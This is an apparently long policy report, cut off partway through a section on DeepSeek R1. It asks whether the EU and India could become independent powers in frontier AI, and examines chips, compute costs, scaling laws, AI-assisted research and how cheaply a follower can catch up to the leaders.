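# Can the EU and India become independent powers in frontier AI? What it would take in compute, capital and talent

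## What an independent pole in frontier AI would be, and where the EU and India stand

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas earlier AI systems each did one job. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies are some months behind, and most other countries rent or download American and Chinese models.

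The European Union has the largest economy of the middle powers, and India has the largest population. Middle powers are states or blocs, other than the United States and China, with substantial economic or technical weight. An independent pole would be a country or bloc that can produce successive generations of frontier models without another power's permission. Whether the EU or India could become one depends on chips, electricity, money and people. It also depends on law, because a government that controls one of these inputs can withhold it.

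Politicians usually discuss the matter as "sovereign AI", meaning AI over which a state or organisation keeps legal and practical control. They often don't specify whether that control covers data, models, chips or data centres. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI efforts, which its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* defines as government-backed projects with a stated strategic purpose and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. By mid-2026 the index held 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Very few of them aim at the frontier. Most of the model projects with a disclosed starting point adapt a foreign model to local needs.

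### Making a frontier model

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train AI models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. South Korean firms lead in the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processors with data. To print the finest patterns on silicon, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands can build, using optics from the German firm Zeiss. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) traces this chain and notes that the laser in one such machine has 457,329 parts. A step in the chain is a chokepoint if one supplier controls it and no other could soon take that supplier's place.

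Developers then need the chips in very large numbers, in buildings with enough power and cooling. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, but developers can rent capacity instead of owning it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented from cloud companies. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers covered, was using about 615,000.

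Once the machines are in place, staff collect and clean training data and run experiments to find out which designs work. The developer then pre-trains the model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the model's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, known as weights or parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers.

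Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a poor guide to what a developer has to pay for. R&D compute covers all computing used to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data and final training runs. Epoch AI found that final runs made up only a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A government that budgets for one training run would therefore cover only a small part of the cost of developing a model.

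Inference is running a trained model to answer requests or do tasks. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Inference can take place wherever the model's weights (its trained parameters) are, so it matters who holds them. Most American frontier developers keep their weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Followers can also use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a shortcut. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, it cannot by itself put a follower ahead of the leader.

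### Three conditions, and three cases that meet only some of them

An independent pole must reach the frontier, stay there over several generations of models, and do both without another power's permission. Staying is a separate condition because the frontier moves quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer that matched the leaders today but kept its training compute constant would be using a fifth as much as they do after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Another power can withhold permission by denying an export licence or by informally pressuring a supplier.

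An American company's data centre in Europe can give European customers access to an American frontier model. The host state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, but the United States has jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found American operators running 48 per cent of them by investment value. The estimate is rough, since the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and 36 per cent of the value had no identifiable operator. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that when a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models, business customers who used them through the big cloud platforms lost access too. The legal duty lay with the model's supplier, so the location of the servers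 did not protect these customers.

European models trained on American chips, such as those of the French company Mistral, have the opposite profile. Mistral holds its models' weights, so no foreign government can switch them off. But Negele and colleagues put European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in late 2025. Each new model also requires new chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip imports for most of the world, including many EU members. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect, but the US government still has the legal authority to issue such a rule.

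Another case is an Indian service that runs a Chinese open-weight model. Nikkei Asia's *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite* describes start-ups that use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. One investor put the savings at an order of magnitude. New Delhi has restricted DeepSeek's Chinese-hosted interfaces, mainly out of concern over where the data are stored, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Running the weights on Indian servers answers that concern. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and it may be quite close to the frontier, since Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. But the Indian company has no say in the next model. If Moonshot stops publishing its weights, or Beijing forces it to stop, the service is left with an ageing copy.

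### Four grades of independence

Between plain dependence and full self-sufficiency there are four grades worth keeping apart.

| Grade | What the country has | What another power can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Assured access | A firm promise that it may use foreign frontier models | The service itself, if the promise fails |
| Control over hosting | Data centres under its own law and operators, with weights stored on them | Newer models and newer chips |
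| Own models | The staff, data and computing to train its own | Newer chips |
| Own chips | Domestic design, manufacture and equipment | Materials and specialist parts |

The cost rises steeply down the table. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that control over hosting for government and critical infrastructure costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while training at the frontier costs billions, compounding yearly. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three aspects of hosting: the territory on which a data centre stands, the nationality of its owner and the nationality of the company whose chips it runs on. A country can have a data centre on its territory that foreign companies own and supply with chips. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that the "sovereign" AI sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS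 and OpenAI often rearranges a dependence without removing it.

An independent pole in frontier AI needs its own frontier models and a supply of chips that no single power can cut off. Full self-sufficiency is not a sensible requirement, because no country would meet it. The United States depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. China has spent heavily on self-sufficiency for two decades but remains several generations behind in advanced lithography, according to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026).

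The useful question about any dependence is therefore whether another state can use it as a weapon. Woodward and Rogoyski take the idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how a state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it. A state is less able to do this when it depends on its target in return. The US needs ASML, but ASML needs its American laser division, and the US claims jurisdiction over many foreign goods made with American technology, so the Dutch monopoly would be hard to use against it. Some threats also take effect faster than others. A supplier can withdraw an online model within days, whereas installed chips keep working, and a chip embargo does harm only as rivals install the next generation. A country with its own models and a data centre full of chips would at least have time to respond.

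### Who leads, and how the two candidates differ

The United States leads in frontier AI, China is second, and no other country is close. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI's figures put China's capability lag, the time its models take to match a capability after it first appears in a leading model, at an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. Other measures show a closer race. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The gap can still be wide on hard tasks. In July 2026 British and American government testers set Moonshot's Kimi K3 to exploit 41 recent flaws in a browser engine. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved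 the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the result compares maximum ability rather than the products as sold. Elsewhere, about two-thirds of the national models that CNAS lists as trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

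The EU is a candidate because it is rich, with a single market of roughly 440 million consumers and a GDP of about €18 trillion. It is also home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, but it hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing. Its difficulty is that 27 states share the powers it would need. Negele and colleagues note that the Union can pass AI regulation by qualified majority, but that tax and budget measures require unanimity and export controls remain mainly national. The Union's main instrument so far is the AI gigafactory, a planned publicly supported data centre with around 100,000 advanced chips, large enough to train very large models. More than 100 experts advising the Commission's AI Office cautioned this year that the next one to two years could be decisive, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*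 (2026).

India's central government can set a budget and sign contracts without negotiating among 27 member states, as the EU must. But India is far poorer per head, and Woodward and Rogoyski list foreign capital and foreign chips as its remaining dependences. Its strength is its people, though many of them work abroad. Negele and colleagues report that 28 per cent of Ireland's AI workforce and 13 per cent of Germany's took their first degree in India. CNAS counts 11 sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country, and places it among the few jurisdictions with working programmes in all three of compute, models and data. Most of this effort, including the models of the government-backed start-up Sarvam, is aimed at serving Indian languages and public services rather than at matching the American leaders.

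### Five views and the facts that divide them

One view is that rising costs leave room for only a few frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. If that trend continues, entering the frontier will soon cost more than any middle power has ever spent on a single technology programme. The opposing view is that followers can catch up cheaply. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, points to open models that have repeatedly closed the gap within months. The two views differ on how quickly the results of the leaders' spending reach everyone else, and whether the leaders can prevent this.

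Another dispute is over whether the EU and India can trust foreign suppliers to keep providing frontier models. Some argue that the models must be built at home because foreign access is too easy to revoke. Bhandari (2026) makes a related argument in *Build, Not Buy*, urging India to ask what the world needs and not merely what applications it can build on someone else's infrastructure. Others think bargaining power can secure access, and the Commission's experts judged that Europe's market size, regulation and industrial base give it substantial leverage. The answer depends on how likely a cut-off is, and on whether the EU or India has anything the US government needs enough to keep its promises in a crisis.

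The remaining view is that the frontier is the wrong target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier. Supporters of this view would fund AI built for one industry or task (vertical AI) and the spread of existing models through the economy. The Commission's experts called non-frontier models an imperfect substitute. Who is right depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth in practice, which may well differ between a hospital, a machine-tool maker and a national cyber defence agency.

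## The view that rising compute costs leave room for only a few

People who expect very few developers to remain at the frontier of AI argue mainly from cost. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power to build them. The leading developers expand their computing faster than chips get cheaper, so each generation of models costs more than the last. Eventually, only companies with enormous revenue or very rich backers can pay for the next one. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reached this conclusion from eight years of cost data and warned that it could concentrate influence over the technology. If the argument holds, entry will cost the EU and India more every year they wait.

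### What more compute buys

Developers judge a newly pre-trained model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

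A scaling law relates this loss to training compute. In its simplest form it reads:

L(C) = E + a / Cᵇ

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a sets the size of the reducible loss and is smaller for developers with better data and methods. The exponent b is a small positive number that determines how fast extra compute shrinks the reducible loss. Researchers estimate the constants by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to their losses, then extend the curve to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it. The formula assumes that the developer divides its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more training data.

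Because b is small, returns to compute diminish. If b were 0.15, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the compute would remove 29 per cent of the reducible loss, and each halving of that loss would take about a hundred times as much compute. A leader with ten times a rival's compute therefore has far less than a tenfold advantage in loss.

The formula doesn't show that the extra compute is wasted, because it doesn't measure what a model can do at a given loss. A small drop in loss may be the difference between a model that abandons a long task and one that finishes it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training.

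That omission is large. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain in capability came from reinforcement learning.

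A model's loss depends closely on compute but is only a rough guide to how useful the model is. This slightly weakens the cost argument. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but a developer that finds better ways to do it can improve its models without a bigger pre-training run.

### Why costs rise although chips get cheaper

Training compute grows fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips grows only 1.49-fold a year. The cost of training therefore rises about 3.4-fold a year (5 divided by 1.49), close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5. But performance per dollar improves unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips.

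An older forecast helps show how reliable such trends are. In June 2024, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Cottier and colleagues, estimated what it had cost to train 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. For each final training run, it counted electricity and a share of the price of the chips, servers and networking equipment, based on how much of the hardware's useful life the run used up. The cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million. The paper predicted that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

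If the cost of a training run grows 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, it reaches $1.3 billion in 2027. At 3.5 times a year, it reaches $6 billion. The leading developers do not publish the cost of single runs, so the forecast can only be checked against their total spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A billion-dollar run would take about a tenth of that quarter's spending. The forecast looks sound and may have been too cautious.

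The $40 million figure for GPT-4 understates the money a newcomer would have needed, because it covers only the hardware's loss of value during the training run. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. A developer can avoid that outlay by renting, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but it needs a cloud company willing to commit tens of thousands of chips to one customer. Cottier and colleagues also examined the full development cost of four models, including experiments and salaries. With company shares counted as pay, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of that cost. Energy accounted for only 2 to 6 per cent, so cheap electricity would do little to lower a newcomer's costs.

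### A developer that starts level and keeps its spending flat

Suppose that a European or Indian developer matches the leaders' training compute today and then spends the same amount every year. Its compute grows only as fast as chips improve. Taking today's level as 1, Epoch AI's growth rates give the following:

| Years from now | Leaders' training compute | Flat spender's training compute | Flat spender's share of the leaders' |
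|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | all |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | about 1/3 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.2 | about 1/11 |
| 3 | 125 | 3.3 | about 1/38 |

The last figure is (5/1.49)³, or about 38. The developer would have to multiply its annual spending by the same factor to remain level in the third year. If it instead doubled its spending every year, which few public programmes have done for long, it would have about a fifth of the leaders' compute by then.

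These numbers rest on the simplifying assumptions that the developer rents new capacity each year at current prices, keeps no old chips and devotes a constant share of its spending to final training runs, and that the leaders maintain their pace. The last assumption is uncertain because Epoch AI has had limited data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025. If the leaders' training compute grew at that rate, the developer with flat spending would have about 1/19 as much after three years.

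The table also leaves out better methods, which make a large difference to what the developer could build. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. A developer with flat spending that benefited at this rate would have the equivalent of 22 times its original compute after three years, and its models would be much better than the ones it started with.

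They would still trail the leaders, who can read the same papers, download the same data and also use their own unpublished methods. A published method may also be worth more to the leaders. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or not at all in small training runs but help more as compute increases. Patel and Han worked at a very small scale and used fairly easy tests, so the gain at the frontier could be quite different.

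With the illustrative exponent of 0.15, a developer whose spending stays flat and who falls 38-fold behind in compute would have a reducible loss about 1.7 times the leaders'. It is hard to say how much that would matter to a hospital or an army. But the example shows why a single large grant, even one big enough to reach the frontier, would not keep a developer there.

### Revenue buys compute

The cost argument is stronger if the developer with the best model attracts customers whose payments buy the chips for its next one. Anthropic is the clearest case. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to about $6 billion in the next. By November, Epoch AI estimated that this spending was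 growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Some of that money buys capacity that competitors would otherwise use. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is itself a frontier developer. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Smaller developers have to pay the higher price without the extra revenue.

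AI firms can also pay for compute with money from other businesses. Google and Meta, for example, can draw on their advertising income. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, yet their models are only months behind, partly because some of the firms belong to larger businesses. The loop hasn't fixed the order among the leaders either. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, but Anthropic has been catching up since.

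The loop also depends on investors. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money to keep building. But in an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

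### AI speeds up AI research

A second loop could matter more. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the developer with the best model may improve it fastest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one skill this research requires, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

Twenty models attempted eight open-ended research tasks, in areas such as fine-tuning and selecting training data. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

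The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach some score and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including salaries. Among frontier models, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

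Progress has been steadier on another measure from the same experiment. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but they are not surpassing the experts nearly as quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, as often happens in real research, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

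Choosing what to work on may be harder still. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 of them with what researchers published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but fell far behind human researchers on concrete approaches.

Evidence from inside the laboratories is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law with steady growth in compute, the fall should slow over time. If compute grows 5 times a year and b is 0.15, the reducible loss shrinks by 21 per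 cent a year, so each year's fall is smaller than the one before. Either the growth of compute or the quality of the methods must therefore have changed.

AI assistance is one possible explanation, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used its existing computing capacity. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison, and it tested the models on a small amount of text. The fall since February is probably real, but one company's curve isn't enough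 to tell how much of it AI caused. If the cause was a one-off release of accumulated research, the effect should fade within a few models, so 2027 may settle the question.

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing the pace of its AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

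A rival explanation is that the same training technique may have sped up progress at OpenAI first and at Anthropic later. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. This explanation would fit METR's finding that the speed-up is only 1.4-fold when the comparison includes models from all developers.

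Even if AI speeds up research considerably, the leaders don't necessarily gain a relative advantage, because a multiplier of 2.3 helps everyone who has the model. Opus 5.5 is on sale, so a laboratory in Paris or Bengaluru can use it to plan experiments for a few hundred dollars a run, and a developer that is short of chips has the most reason to want those savings. If both sides use the same assistant, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same.

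The gap widens when the leaders have a better assistant than the one they sell. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a much lower loss than GPT-6.2, its latest public model. The leaders can also afford to run more assistants for longer. In the TasteVal experiments, an older model, Opus 5.0, chose experiments more efficiently when it reasoned for longer. The longest reasoning setting raised its efficiency by a further 38 per cent and its cost by 53 per cent, although the confidence interval for the efficiency gain included zero. A supplier or its government could also refuse to let a foreign competitor use the best models for research. The second loop would then put followers at a disadvantage even if they could afford the chips.

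### How much compute is left for others

The weakest step in the argument is the last, from high costs to room for only a few. Many chips were outside the leading laboratories at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's operational AI compute, and that the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15 per cent. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but its frontier laboratory probably used less than half of that, and the rest served cloud customers and other products. These estimates are tentative, mainly because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how the two companies divide their chips.

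The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, assuming a three-month delay between a chip's sale and its first use. xAI used about 600,000 to 700,000 of them, or roughly 4 per cent. By that standard, there was enough hardware for several more frontier developers. An entrant would have lacked the money to outbid the existing users, including smaller AI companies, firms running open-weight models and social media companies whose recommendation systems choose posts and advertisements. Many of these users hold long-term contracts.

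This spare capacity may not last. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production allows. For them to keep quadrupling it, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically; otherwise the leaders' growth will slow.

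A slowdown in the leaders' compute growth would greatly change the flat-budget example. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter currently grows 2.5 times a year. If the leaders' training compute grew at that rate instead of 5 times a year, a developer with flat spending would have about a fifth of their compute after three years, rather than 1/38. A developer that doubled its spending every year would gain on the leaders, because its compute would grow about 3 times a year. Keeping pace would take budget increases of about 70 per cent a year, which is steep, but governments have managed increases on that scale in wartime or in a space race. Rising costs limit how many frontier developers there can be, but not which countries they come from, so a state prepared to spend that much could in principle back one of the few.

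But a slowdown would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage if it happened because they had absorbed most of the chip supply. Everyone else would have to share what remained, and a newcomer could expand only by taking chips from the companies best able to pay for them. The leaders would still have most of the installed machines. With less new hardware arriving, progress would depend more on research, where the leaders may have better AI assistants.

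Growth could also slow because investors lose patience. Epoch AI notes that rapid growth in spending is not guaranteed after 2026. If growth slowed, data centre operators would have spare capacity, chip makers would have fewer orders, and prices would probably fall. A government that did not need a quick return could buy while private companies were cutting back. It would already need a team able to use the machines and the political will to spend heavily on a technology that investors had just marked down.

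## The view that a follower can catch up cheaply

Matching a frontier model some months later costs less than building it first. Supporters of the fast-follower view think the saving is large enough for a mid-sized company to stay close behind the leaders without spending as much as they do. They point mainly to Chinese developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones. If companies can do that under American chip export controls, a European or Indian company with easier access to Nvidia's chips might do it too.

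### Why repeating a result costs less than finding it

Leading developers spend heavily on finding out what works. Once one of them releases a model, its competitors know that its capabilities are achievable and where to focus their effort. They also learn from published papers, from staff who change jobs and from studying the model's behaviour. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories had reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, despite limited public information.

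Waiting also makes the same result cheaper. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, rises as researchers find better training methods and better data. Patel and Han's experiments implied a gain of about 1.9-fold a year, and each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. Multiplied together, these rates cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability about 2.8-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12 million in two. The estimate is rough because Patel and Han worked only with small models.

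Epoch AI's data on individual models show how much compute a follower can save. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is little more than a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023 and perhaps a tenth of what it used for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5.

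Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can save even more. It needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By March 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models, and alleged that MiniMax alone had extracted over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

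A distilled model has to be fairly large to perform nearly as well as the original. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than on other work. To build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, a developer probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower can skip pre-training by training an open-weight model further, but then it relies on whoever made that model.

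The table below combines these savings to estimate roughly how much training compute a follower needs to match what the leaders had some months earlier. It assumes that the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, that algorithmic efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year and that distillation saves a further factor of three, which is a guess.

| Follower's lag | Share of the leaders' current training compute it needs | Share it needs with distillation |
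|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 47% | 16% |
| 8 months | 22% | 7% |
| 12 months | 11% | 4% |

This is close to what has happened. Chinese developers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute have been about seven months behind on average. The match may be partly luck, because the tenfold gap is in all compute spending, not just training runs. More importantly, each figure is a share of a growing total. If the leaders' compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a follower that wants to hold its lag steady must also expand fivefold a year, even though it spends only a small fraction of what they do.

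### Evidence from two stock-market filings

If following is cheap because the leaders have already done the experiments, followers should devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final training runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu examined this for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), after MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The listing documents disclosed each company's spending on R&D compute.

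Denain and Wu used MiniMax's spending for the year to September 2025 and Z.ai's for the year to June 2025. Companies pay for a model's development some months before they release it, so the two researchers compared each sum with the models released in a window one quarter later. They estimated the cost of each final run as follows:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

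Training compute is measured in FLOP and peak speed in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Denain and Wu put it at 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and lower for reinforcement learning. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the answer varied. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

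| Company and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai looks much like OpenAI. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the estimates are loose. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only rented computing, so its true share may be lower. The figures also measure spending rather than arithmetic operations,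 and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

Even with better data, the share would be an uncertain test, because a follower that saves on some experiments may spend the savings on others and end up with a share like a leader's. The totals are more informative. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third of what OpenAI did. GLM-4.6, which Z.ai released at the end of the period studied, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o3-mini from eight months earlier. That is a good result for the money, but about seven-eighths of Z.ai's spending went on work other than final runs, so it still needed a research programme even as a follower.

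### DeepSeek R1 and the $5.6 million figure

The belief that a follower can catch up cheaply comes in large part from DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. A month earlier, in its technical report on V3, the base model for R1, DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

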